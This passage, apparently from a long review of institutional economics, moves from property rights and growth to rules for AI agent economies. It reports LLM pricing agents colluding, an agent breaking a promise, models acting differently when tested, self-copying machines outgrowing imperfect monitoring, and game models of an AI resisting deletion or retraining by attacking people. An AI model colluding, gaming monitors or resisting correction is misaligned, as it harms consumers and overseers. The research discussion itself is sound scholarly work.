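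The result supports the old argument that people invest more in what they expect to keep, but it gives little support to de Soto's claim about collateral. A bank that lends to a poor family looks for steady wages, which a title doesn't provide. Titles may matter more where people are less secure in their homes to begin with. When Peru gave titles to more than a million urban households, Erica Field found in a 2007 study that people worked more hours away from home, apparently because they no longer had to stay and guard their homes.

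### China as the hard case

China's growth is evidence against the claim that prosperity requires secure legal rights and a constrained executive. Its economy grew by nearly 10 per cent a year for three decades after 1978, according to official figures, yet its constitution did not protect private property until 2004, and its courts answer to the Communist Party.

One explanation is that people became much more secure even though the law changed little. Under Mao, collectives pooled the harvest. From the late 1970s, villages let households farm their own plots and keep whatever they grew beyond a quota. That was enough to make farmers grow more, even though the collective still owned the land and they could not sell it. Justin Yifu Lin estimated in 1992 that the switch to household farming produced about half of the growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984.

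Local officials may have had their own reasons to protect investors, including the revenue they kept under China's version of federalism. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders whose economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted. In a 2012 study of the party's Central Committee, Victor Shih and colleagues found that connections to top leaders mattered, but found no evidence that growth did. Chong-En Bai, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song describe a system of "special deals", in which a local government exempts favoured firms from bad rules and blocks their competitors. These deals resemble the baker's purchased monopoly, except that thousands of local governments competed to offer them.

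Informal substitutes probably helped too. In *Law, Finance, and Economic Growth in China* (2005), Franklin Allen, Jun Qian and Meijun Qian found that private firms outside the formal financial system grew fastest, relying on reputation and personal relationships. This agrees with Acemoglu and Johnson's finding that people can work around weak courts, but it doesn't explain how firms coped with a state that could take everything they owned. The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang argued in *How China Escaped the Poverty Trap* (2016) that reformers first used existing weak institutions to start markets, and that the markets then created demand for better institutions.

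Acemoglu and Robinson gave another answer in *Why Nations Fail* (2012), arguing that an authoritarian state can grow quickly by copying existing technology but will eventually block the innovation that further growth needs. China's growth has since fallen to about 5 per cent a year. In 2021 the government barred companies that tutor schoolchildren in core subjects from making a profit, which destroyed most of the industry's market value within days. But growth also slowed in Japan and South Korea as they caught up with richer countries, and China's population is ageing and its housing boom has collapsed. The prediction that growth will end is also very hard to refute because it gives no date.

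China's growth refutes the claim that a poor country needs Western-style property law to grow fast for a generation. But Chinese farmers and firms had more secure property in 1990 than in 1970, so the case doesn't show that security is unimportant. Those who argue that security causes growth have to measure it independently, because if they infer from growth that property must have been secure in practice, no country could count as evidence against them.

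### The 2024 prize and its critics

In October 2024 Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson won the Nobel prize in economics "for studies of how institutions are formed and affect prosperity". The committee cited their evidence on colonies and their theory of political change. In that theory, an elite facing revolt may promise to share its wealth, but the protesters expect it to break the promise once they go home. Extending the vote makes the promise credible because it hands the people the power to decide. Hartley's *Reconsidering Why Some Nations Fail — and Others Prosper* describes institutional economics as very theoretical before the laureates' work.

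The award revived the dispute over the data. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024), passed on a colleague's complaints about data quality, a weak instrument and selection bias. The blogger had not examined the study, and added that the theory could still be right even if the data also fitted other theories. In *Contemporary Governance & Contemporary Prosperity & Past Settler Colonialism & Its Ilk*, DeLong questions what one can infer from such correlations without a structural model of how each part of the story produces the next.

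Other critics objected to describing settler colonies as having good institutions. Settlers in Australia and North America had secure property partly because they had taken it from people whose own claims the law ignored. The laureates' argument is about which rules made later societies rich, so it can still be right even if these critics are. But a high national score for secure property may reflect only how secure property was for the people the law counted as owners.

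Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, emphasizes the growth of useful knowledge and gives rules a smaller role. He still thinks that innovation needs a society in which people whose interests it threatens can't block it.

### Security, legal forms and reform

The claim that some security of property matters has the best support. The evidence for it includes Dell's boundary, the houses in Buenos Aires and Chinese rice harvests, each with different weaknesses. Laboratory economies in which participants could steal from each other also support it. The evidence doesn't establish how much security a country needs, and it is consistent with several ways of providing that security.

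Whether particular legal forms matter is much less clear. English and French law produce very different courts, yet Acemoglu and Johnson found that this made no difference to income. Chinese villagers responded to a right to the harvest even though they didn't own the land. But legal forms do matter for some purposes. A law that took effect in China in 2003 gave farmers clearer rights to lease out their plots, and Amalavoyal Chari and colleagues found in 2021 that land then moved to more productive farmers. Custom may be enough for a family to keep its field, but renting it to a stranger is easier with a contract that a court will recognize.

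Whether reformers can establish good rules is a separate question, because a rule that works where it developed may fail where officials or citizens have no reason to follow it. Peru's abolition of communal tenure looked like a modern reform but left peasants with less protection. Even the titles in Buenos Aires proved hard to maintain. Galiani and Schargrodsky later found that many plots had returned to informal ownership because families didn't register sales and inheritances when the legal process cost too much.

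The best evidence for imposed reform comes from the parts of Germany that Napoleon's armies controlled, where the French abolished guild privileges and serfdom and introduced equality before the law. Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson and Davide Cantoni found in 2011 that areas with more extensive French reforms urbanized faster after 1850. In 2016, Michael Kopsidis and Daniel Bromley disputed both the dating of the reforms and the causal argument, pointing out that coal explains much of where German industry grew. If the finding is right, outsiders can sometimes install better rules, but the French had also defeated the old elite and stayed long enough to remove its privileges.

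## Which conditions behind human rules fail for AI agents?

Gurney and Morstatter (2026) point out in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* that economists have observed a great many institutions, but all with human participants. A merchant at the Champagne fairs, for example, had one body and one name, owned goods that officials could seize, and wanted to come back the next year. Property, contract and punishment depend on facts like these. They may not hold for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out many steps, including transactions, with little supervision.

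### What a fine assumes

The farmers' fine of 5 worked because someone could find the raider the next morning and he had a harvest to pay it from. Suppose an AI agent whose account never holds more than 3 takes one farmer's place. If it has an even chance of having to pay, its expected loss from raiding is at most 1.5, which is less than the 2 it gains. Raising the fine to 500 makes no difference. A court can jail a person who has no money, but jail deters people because they value their liberty. An agent may not, since its goals depend on its training and instructions. If its owner will delete it after one job, it also has no future trade to protect.

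Courts are also slow compared with agents. If a court takes thirty days to hear a complaint, an agent that closes one deal a minute will have made 43,200 more deals by the hearing. If the agent cheated in all those deals, a penalty meant for one breach would be trivial.

Human rules also depend on rough equality of strength. California's gold miners could settle on equal claims because one armed man was about as dangerous as another. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, law protects only people whose help is essential to enforcing it. For now, people have the advantage over AI agents because they can switch them off. If agents came to do most of the work of production and policing, people could end up like Hume's weak creatures, with no essential help they could withhold.

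Today the simple answer to most of these problems is to treat the agent as a tool and punish whoever runs it. A company that uses a pricing agent, for example, can be found and fined. This answer fails when nobody can trace the owner, or when the harm exceeds what the owner can pay.

### One act of copying under three sets of rules

Human law has no experience of a person who becomes two. Gurney and Morstatter built a small simulation to show how much then depends on the rules. Sixteen providers know how to plan routes, and the simulation makes one exact copy of each provider's skill. Eight customers post 64 prepaid tasks, which compete for four computing slots. The same events run under three sets of rules:

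| | Copy as new supplier | Copy as licensed capacity | Copy as successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the copied skill | The copy | The original provider | The copy |
| Who owes the task | The copy | A temporary program with no account | The original and the copy jointly |
| Who gets paid | The copy | The original provider | Whichever of the two does the task |
| Participants at the end | 40 | 24, plus 64 temporary programs | 40 |

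The tasks follow the same routes and finish at the same times in all three runs. An observer with only the technical record couldn't tell how many suppliers the market had or whom to sue.

The simulation doesn't test what happens when something goes wrong. Every task succeeds, so nobody fails in a duty. Providers start with empty accounts, so it never matters that a successor inherits its source's commitments but none of its money. Gurney and Morstatter add that the simulation has no bearing on efficiency, incentives or realism, so we can't use it to judge which rules would work best.

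Suppose a provider does a job badly and owes the customer 60. If its copy counts as a new supplier, the copy has the same skill but none of the debt. The owner can move all future work to the copy and leave the customer with a claim on an empty account. Under the licensing rules, the duty to pay falls on a temporary program that never had an account, so the customer recovers nothing unless the rules also apply to the provider who collects the fees. The successor rules seem better for the customer, who can claim from either the original or the copy, but a copy that inherits the duty without the money may be unable to pay.

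People can already do something similar by running up debts in one company's name and then starting another. Setting up a company takes money and effort, which limits how often they do this, but copying software takes much less of both.

Copying also undermines voting rules that give each member one vote. If one member can make a thousand copies of itself overnight, those copies could form a two-thirds majority. A unanimity rule also fails, because every copy would have a veto.

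### When a new name is cheap

An agent with a new name also escapes its reputation. The trader who could gain 50 by cheating stayed honest because he would have lost future trade worth 90. If he can buy a new identity for 20, he can cheat, pay the 20 and go on trading as a stranger, which leaves him 30 better off. He gains from cheating whenever a new name costs less than 50, however much his future trade is worth.

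*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analysed this problem for the early internet, where people could change their identity with a few keystrokes. In its model, players meet in random pairs each round, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the victim loses 1. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

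If names are permanent, players can cooperate with every newcomer and punish only known cheats. Full cooperation then lasts as long as no more than half the players leave each round. If players can change names freely, a cheat can come back as a newcomer. The players could still deter him by agreeing that nobody will ever cooperate again after a single breach, but then one malicious player or one accidental breach would end cooperation for everybody.

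Friedman and Resnick prove that when such mistakes sometimes happen, no arrangement in a large population does much better than making newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting bad treatment until they have earned a good reputation. The trader would have to work without profit for his first eight trades under any new name. That costs him about 51 of the 90, just enough to deter him from cheating. But an honest newcomer bears the same loss, because other traders can't tell him from a returning cheat.

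A fee of 50 for each new name would let traders trust newcomers at once. Friedman and Resnick object that fees exclude people who have little to gain from joining, such as an honest trader who expects to earn only 30 before he leaves. A bond of 50 excludes fewer of them, because a trader gets it back if he leaves with a clean record. But someone has to hold the money and decide who cheated, and traders then need a way to keep that person honest. An agent that never has 50 in its account also needs its owner to post the bond.

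Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person one permanent identifier in each community, issued so that it doesn't reveal who they are. This can work for people because an issuer can count them. The number of copies of an agent that copies itself isn't fixed, so the identifier would have to belong to a person or company behind the agent.

### Machines that make more of themselves

Fees and reputations influence agents that have something to lose. Competition can also shape a population of machines that want nothing, by determining which ones multiply. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines build machines. Each firm runs one machine and chooses only how much electricity to give it. The machine's software sets how much of the output becomes new machines and how much becomes goods for people, and it copies itself onto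 every machine it builds. A machine wears out after one period, so the best software builds exactly one replacement and devotes the rest of its output to people.

Suppose a copying error creates software that builds slightly more than one replacement. If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay anything for these machines. Firms then have no reason to give them enough electricity to multiply, and the efficient economy can be stable. If buyers can't tell machines apart, the faster copiers get as much electricity as the others and spread. Ely and Szentes show that in the only stable outcome of this second case, machines produce only machines and people consume nothing.

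One might expect good but imperfect monitoring to give a result close to the efficient one, but it doesn't. Suppose buyers see a report of how many machines a machine has built, with an error of at most *a* in either direction. A machine that builds *h* replacements looks normal unless its report exceeds 1 + *a*. Even if people destroyed all its offspring whenever a report gave it away, its line would grow each generation by a factor of at least

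*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*),

where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is no greater than *x*. At *h* = 1 this factor is 1. A slightly higher *h* raises the first term in proportion but barely lowers the second, because errors close to the maximum are very rare. Some small deviation therefore always outgrows the efficient machines. Ely and Szentes prove that however accurate the reports are, the only stable outcome is again the one in which people consume nothing.

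The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes. Suppose reports can be off by up to 0.1, with errors becoming steadily rarer towards that limit. A machine that builds 1.01 replacements goes undetected 99.5 per cent of the time, so its line grows by about 0.5 per cent a generation. Such machines would go from one in a million to about one in fifty in 2,000 generations. If the reports were ten times as accurate, the fastest-growing deviation would need about 200,000 generations for the same rise. Better monitoring may therefore greatly delay the outcome without changing it.

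The model's most questionable assumption is that machines install their own software and people can't change it. At present, the factory that makes a computer chip doesn't determine which AI model runs on it. If people install software from a tested master copy, an error in one machine doesn't pass to the next. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich raise a broader objection to the related argument that natural selection will give AI systems drives for survival and dominance. They point out that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian, and find the argument unconvincing as it stands.

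But people may gradually give up control over copying as AI systems do more of the work of designing their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) suggests that the traits of later systems would then depend on how well earlier ones designed and spread their descendants. Ely and Szentes's result is best read as a warning about that situation. The machines exploit poor measurement much as North's grocer did with his dry oranges, though nobody has to intend the fraud.

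### Do stated rules bind current agents?

Most current agents run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and take instructions, called a prompt, in ordinary words. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let such agents set prices in markets with few sellers. The agents quickly raised prices above the competitive level without being told to, partly to avoid starting a price war. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the prompt's wording substantially changed how high prices went. Economists had seen simpler pricing algorithms collude before, but *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that those often needed long training and that competitors could exploit them.

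*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language models also divide up markets. It used Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms could each make two products, one at a cost of 40 and the other at a cost of 50, and the product that was cheaper for one firm to make was more expensive for the other. If the price of each product is 100 minus half the quantity sold, competing firms both sell both products, and each earns about 1,444 a round. If each sells only its cheaper product, each earns 1,800, and buyers pay 70 instead of about 63. Either firm could gain 200 for one round by selling in the other's market, but it would lose about 356 in every later round if the other retaliated. The agents settled into this kind of division, although they couldn't talk to each other.

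Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used this market to test whether rules help. They ran it 90 times under each of three conditions, with pairs of agents built on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all smaller models from 2025. The first condition had no rules against collusion. In the second, the prompt prohibited collusion and market division and warned that someone might monitor the firm's decisions. In the third, a program monitored the firms' output and could issue a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Each firm saw its own status every round and could earn relief by diversifying its production.

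| | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The prohibition in the prompt had no reliable effect, and the GPT-5 Mini pairs colluded more with it than without it. Sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings of models. By the same arithmetic as for the farmers' fine, a first fine of 630 (35 per cent of the 1,800 above) outweighs the extra 356 if a firm expects to pay it more than about 56 per cent of the time.

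The large fall in severe collusion should be discounted somewhat, because the same people designed the sanctions and ran the test, and the sanctions target the measures used to score collusion. Those measures record how far each firm specializes and how far one firm dominates each product. If both firms instead made 30 units of each product, buyers would still pay 70 and each firm would earn 1,500, more than under competition, yet the run would score zero for collusion. The monitoring program might have caught this, since it also looked for output that moved together or hardly varied. Profits fell under the sanctions, but fines caused part of the drop, so it doesn't show how much buyers gained.

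The comparison also can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices, which reminded each firm every round how to recover its standing. A fourth condition with notices but no fines would help separate them. Still, the notices rarely prevented every violation. In the law merchant model, a perfect court hears no cases, whereas 81 of the 90 runs that allowed sanctions involved at least one warning, fine or suspension. The agents seem to have responded more to penalties than to the announcement of them.

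In this study, two agents built on the same model didn't collude more than two built on different models, so the results don't support the worry that copied agents are more prone to collusion.

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) gave agents the means to trade and hold elections but no instructions about how to use them. They ran 24 small worlds, each with six agents built on GPT or DeepSeek models, for 25 simulated days. Agents used up energy every day and could get more only by solving cybersecurity puzzles, of which there were three a day. In six of the twelve main worlds, the elected leader decided who got the puzzles, while in the other six the leader had only the title and the computer assigned puzzles at random. Inequality was 0.085 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the worlds where the leader assigned the puzzles, although puzzles went unassigned on fewer days.

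Zhang and Shang then changed the wording and the consequences separately. Deleting the instruction to survive barely changed how often agents rescued each other with gifts of energy, and agents still competed for office when it had a neutral name. But when running out of energy no longer stopped an agent from acting, transfers fell from 41 to 1. A fine in energy would presumably not have deterred any agent under that condition. Agents kept competing for the puzzles, which still mattered to them.

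This fits the distinction between a written rule and one that people follow, but the evidence is thin. The fall from 41 to 1 comes from comparing four worlds with four others, and all but one of the lost transfers came from the two worlds with GPT agents. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that no existing experiment amounts to a society of AI agents, which would need many agents with independent goals under shared rules. They warn that a rule about taking turns may work for a few agents and fail when many flood the channel.

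Zhang and Shang's software also made some breaches impossible rather than just penalizing them. For example, no agent could spend energy it didn't have. Such limits don't need a judge, but they hold only if the software has no gaps. Lee and colleagues note that agents might use their autonomy to get around a platform's rules and penalties.

### Where agents may be easier to bind than people

The fairs needed a judge because merchants couldn't see one another's past dealings, but a platform can record everything that agents do on it. Zhang and Shang linked all 3,954 messages in their worlds to the events that followed. One agent promised another a puzzle in return for its support, won the election and gave the puzzles to three others. The log showed the breach without any witness, and the agent later wrote, "I made you a promise and I broke it". Such a log would also have helped the trader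 Abūn, whom a rumour nearly ruined. But a complete record doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand it. A search of the messages alone found 169 apparent promises, but it had mistaken requests and hypothetical remarks for commitments. Agents can also hide signals in ordinary messages, or in the prices and quantities they choose.

Software also allows firmer promises. A program can hold a buyer's payment and release it on delivery, so neither side has to trust the other to perform first. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published their sanctions in advance with a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text, which would expose an enforcer who secretly rewrote the rules. This deals with part of the watchman problem, although whoever controls the computer can still switch it off.

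Inspectable code would help most, since perfect transparency allowed the efficient economy in Ely and Szentes's model to survive. But Ely and Szentes doubt that people can predict a machine's choices even when they have its code, and people certainly can't do this for language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Copying is a partial substitute, because a trading partner could run an exact copy of an agent through a thousand trial deals before risking any money, which nobody can do with a human merchant. The trials are informative only if the agent behaves the same way in real deals, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite evidence that models can act differently when they infer that someone is testing them.

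## What framework rules have been proposed for an order of AI agents?

A program that holds a buyer's payment until delivery can stop two agents from cheating each other in a single sale. An economy of agents also needs rules about what an agent may own, who pays when it does harm, and which markets it may enter. Proposals differ in which of these rules are basic and in whether software, courts or the participants' own interests enforce them.

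### Property inside a computer

In 1988, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler made one of the earliest proposals, for markets in which programs trade with each other inside computers. They called these markets agoric systems, after the *agora*, the marketplace of a Greek city. An operating system normally decides how much memory and processor time each program gets, but in an agoric system programs buy both. A program that sorts records well earns money from other programs and can rent more memory, while one that earns nothing eventually loses its memory.

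The basic rule is property. Each piece of software keeps its data and money where other software can't reach them, and other software can only send it requests. The computer enforces this rule by making theft impossible, so nobody has to catch or fine thieves.

However, a wall doesn't stop a seller from cheating. A program that has sold a sorted list can still deliver an unsorted one. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point to another way software can support a promise, which the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed in 2004. Suppose each farmer sends a program to play the season for him, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. If both send a program that produces when the other's code is identical to its own and raids otherwise, both produce and earn 10. A farmer who sends any other program faces a raider and gets at most 4, so neither gains by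 switching. This works for short programs, but reading a language model's code doesn't reveal what it will do.

Neither method reaches beyond the computer. An agent that rents a warehouse or hires a plumber needs rules that people will enforce too.

### Someone to sue

Hadfield and Koh start with identity, which they point out is partly a legal invention even for humans. The Qin state in China imposed surnames in the fourth century BC so that it could tax and conscript people, and an Athenian had to register as a citizen before he could own land or use the courts. Firms still have to register before they can sue or be sued, but there is no comparable system for AI agents.

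One option is to register every agent to a person or company that is liable for everything it does. But the law rarely makes people pay for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and it usually holds employers liable only for what employees do within the scope of their job. If an owner tells an agent to "make $1 million", it is hard to say what falls outside the job.

A strict rule would avoid that question, but it works only on owners who can pay. An owner with little to lose has the same incentive to run a dangerous agent as a businessman with limited liability has to take a bad gamble.

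The other option is to make the agent a legal person, as the law did with corporations. The agent would hold assets in its own name, and a court could seize them to compensate victims even if nobody could trace the owner. But an owner could put 5 in the agent's account, withdraw the profits every day and leave victims only the 5 to share. Personhood therefore protects victims only if the law also requires each agent to hold enough capital or insurance.

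A court would also have to decide how many agents it was dealing with. Suppose a shipping company runs 1,000 copies of one model, each with 5 in its account, and one copy causes a loss of 2,000. The victim can collect the full 2,000 if all the copies count as one person, but only 5 if each copy is a separate person. The court would face the same question when deciding on a punishment, since suspending one copy achieves little if the other 999 have the same fault. In a March 2026 paper, Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein examined how to count AIs for liability.

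Registration makes it possible to keep records of conduct, but Hadfield and Koh doubt that more records are always better. A permanent blacklist would shut out an agent that broke one contract by accident, and buyers who can see long histories may all choose the same few established agents. Agents might also falsify their records or sell them, and buying a clean record would help a cheat as much as being able to take a new name easily.

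Hadfield and Koh also expect governments to license agents for work such as law, finance or running a power grid, much as they license people. An agent might first need special training and tests, and might have to trade only on approved platforms. Either a public body or private regulators could run the scheme. As with other rules of entry, established firms would have a reason to make the tests expensive. The regulator would also lack information, since judging an advanced AI model may require access to data and training methods that its developer keeps secret, whereas a car can be crash-tested without visiting the factory.

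A proposal from March 2026 would divide power among the agents, with some making rules, others carrying out tasks and others judging disputes. The English settlement of 1688 used a similar division to restrain the Crown. It worked because the Crown and Parliament had different interests, whereas the agents may all be copies of one model. Suppose each of three agents has a 5 per cent chance of approving an improper payment. All three would approve it once in 8,000 times if their mistakes were independent, but once in 20 if they shared the same flaw. Hadfield and Koh warn that copying agents within and between firms could produce such shared errors across the economy.

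### How far to seal off agent markets

Shared errors are more dangerous when agents trade faster than people can follow. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped wipe about $1 trillion off the value of American shares within minutes. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), mostly Google DeepMind researchers, therefore make the boundary between agent markets and the human economy the basic rule in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which agents trade with each other. On the present course, they expect a large sandbox economy to emerge without anyone designing it, and to be wide open to the rest of the economy.

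One way to separate the agents' economy from the human one is to give agents their own currency. Suppose two assistants want the same hotel room for their users. One gives up the room in return for some of the agent currency, then spends it on something its user wants more. Regulators could then limit how much of this currency people exchange for ordinary money. If agents held tokens worth $1 billion and could convert only $10 million a day, a panic could convert at most 1 per cent of them on the first day. Officials would have time to act, though anyone who had relied on the tokens would still lose.

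Tomašev and colleagues concede that a fully sealed market would be useless, since agents have to trade with people, and recognize that no single person or firm controls how open the market is. Each firm can gain by letting its own agents deal directly in dollars, while the risk of a crash falls mostly on others. A separate currency therefore needs an authority that can stop firms from bypassing it, which again raises the problem of enforcement. It also doesn't address their worry that people who can afford the most capable assistants may pull further ahead, because more capable assistants tend to negotiate better deals.

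### The rules that already exist

Current law mostly treats an agent as its user's tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every American state has adopted, lets software form a binding contract even if no person knew of it at the time. The contract binds the people or companies on each side, not the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and made the airline compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

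Lawmakers have so far resisted legal personhood for AI. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the EU consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but no such law followed. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person.

Technical standards deal mainly with how agents communicate and prove what their users authorized. The Model Context Protocol connects AI models to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets agents find and message each other. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, adds signed records of what a user allowed an agent to buy. These records help a court decide whether an agent exceeded its instructions, but a standard can't determine who should bear the loss if the agent did.

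### Why conflict might be the default

Like Miller and Drexler, Salib and Goldstein (2026) treat property and contract as basic in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, but their aim is to prevent a war between people and AIs. They are concerned with systems that can plan strategically, have goals somewhat different from people's, and are too powerful for people to control reliably but not powerful enough to win a conflict without risk. They don't think today's systems have reached this point.

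Under present law such an AI would be its owner's property. If it served 40 per cent of the owner's goals and a newer system would serve 80 per cent, the owner would want to delete or retrain it. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to resist, and the police and army would support the owner. The owner would benefit from replacing the AI, but the danger would extend to everyone else.

Salib and Goldstein reduce this to a game. To "attack" means to disempower the other side permanently, which for people includes switching the AI off or changing its goals. To "ignore" means to leave the other side alone. In each cell the AI's result comes first:

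| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

As in the two farmers' game, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end with 1000, although each could have had 3000. A fine won't help, because the AI already expects people to switch it off and has nothing more to lose.

The figures are invented, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit. If mutual attack left each side with −1000, for example, ignoring an attacker would be better than fighting back, and neither side would be certain to attack. They chose the prisoners' dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to escape. That makes it a good test of a remedy, but it doesn't show that we should expect conflict.

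### Why protection from harm isn't enough

An obvious remedy is to forbid people to delete AIs or change their goals. People could still make an AI work for them all day, so Salib and Goldstein replace "attack" with "exploit" for people, and "ignore" with "obey" for the AI:

| | People exploit | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1500, 3500 | 3000, 3000 |

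The remedy works with these figures because people always do better by exploiting the AI, and an AI that expects this gets 1500 by obeying and only 1000 by attacking. But the peace depends on people continuing to exploit it. If they became kinder and left the AI alone, it would gain 5000 by attacking them.

The peace also depends on the exact figures. The law transfers 1500 from people to the AI. A transfer of less than 1000 wouldn't persuade the AI to obey, and one of more than 2000 would leave people with less than the 3000 they get by ignoring it. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3999 instead of 5000, even a transfer of 1000 would leave people with only 2999, so no transfer would satisfy both sides. Protection can keep the peace in this game only if such an attack is worth more than 4000.

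Even a workable transfer may not be credible. Every unit the AI gains comes from people, who would be better off taking it back. If the AI expects them to do so, it faces the first game again. The danger grows if people expect AIs to become stronger, because people then have a reason to attack while they can still win.

### How small trades could keep the peace

People and AIs can't solve this by signing a peace treaty, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to hear the complaint. Ordinary contracts are different. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use for its own purposes, and a court could enforce that bargain. Salib and Goldstein show what enforcement does to a single sale, with the buyer's result first:

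| | Seller keeps the goods | Seller delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer keeps the money, no contract | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Buyer pays, no contract | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |
| Buyer keeps the money, enforceable contract | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Buyer pays, enforceable contract | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

Without a contract, the sale never happens, because each side gains by cheating. A contract makes each side better off keeping its promise. The AI also needs property rights, or its owner could confiscate what it earned. It needs the right to sue anyone who damages it, because otherwise people could threaten it instead of making it offers. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese because they couldn't recover a debt from someone the Inquisition had imprisoned.

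A sale brings each side only 3, while a successful attack brings 5000. But the two sides can trade again tomorrow, and after an attack they can't. After 1,667 sales each side has earned 5001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the choice between trade and attack becomes:

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5000 | over 5000, over 5000 |

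This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more sales, but the discounted total has a limit, however many sales there are. With a discount factor of *δ* from one sale to the next, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which reaches 5000 only if *δ* is at least 0.9994. At the medieval traders' 0.9, it is worth 30. But *δ* is higher when sales are closer together. If income a year away is worth 0.9 of income today, about 176 evenly spaced sales a year are enough to reach 5000. Since AIs and people might make billions of contracts, the argument can still hold when discounting is included.

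Another assumption is a more serious problem. In the model, a player who attacks ends with 5000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. In the paper's appendix, for example, three rounds of trade bring 12 and an attack leaves the attacker with 10, so both sides trade to the end. But an AI that had earned 8 from two rounds wouldn't normally lose it by attacking in the third. If it kept the 8, attacking would leave it with 18, more than the 12 from trading. Gains from past trade therefore don't deter an attack. To keep the peace, each side must always expect more from future trade than it could seize, which is the same condition that kept the traders honest.

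Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium in the last table, since a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If trade is worth 6000, the AI should trade only if it thinks people are more likely than not to trade too. It has to put the chance at about 91 per cent if trade is worth 5100, but only about 17 per cent if trade is worth 10,000. For this reason Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early, while people could still dominate AIs at little risk. Giving up that advantage would show that people meant to trade.

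They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, and in a randomized experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This makes the mechanism plausible, but nobody involved could have expected to do without the other side permanently. Heavy trade also did not stop Britain and Germany from going to war in 1914.

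### If AIs no longer need people

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails once people have nothing to offer, but argue that this may take much longer than most expect because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, while an accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer still hires him, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might pay them to maintain its computers so that it could use its capacity for something more valuable.

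Whether it would do so depends on what the AI is short of. Suppose a repair takes an AI one hour of chip time and one unit of energy, while a human repairer uses no chip time but needs three units of energy for food, heat and transport. An AI that is short of chips hires the person. An AI that is short of energy does the repair itself and has a reason to take the person's energy too. Salib and Goldstein say this, and suggest that a powerful AI might remove the shortage by inventing better sources of energy, though their argument doesn't guarantee it.

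Comparative advantage shows only that trade can benefit both sides, not that it beats conquest. Salib and Goldstein argue that an attacker loses its trading partners because it kills them. But instead of killing people, a conqueror could force them to work, a bargain Buchanan called the slave contract.

Peace may survive on terms that get worse and worse for people. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 per cent from fighting and prefers any peace that gives it more. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, it expects 72 per cent from fighting and people expect 8, so it will accept peace only if people keep no more than 28 per cent. If it is 99 per cent sure of winning and the war would destroy only 2 per cent of resources, people can keep no more than about 3 per cent. Both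 sides would still prefer peace to war, so this counts as a success in the model.

### If people take the rights back

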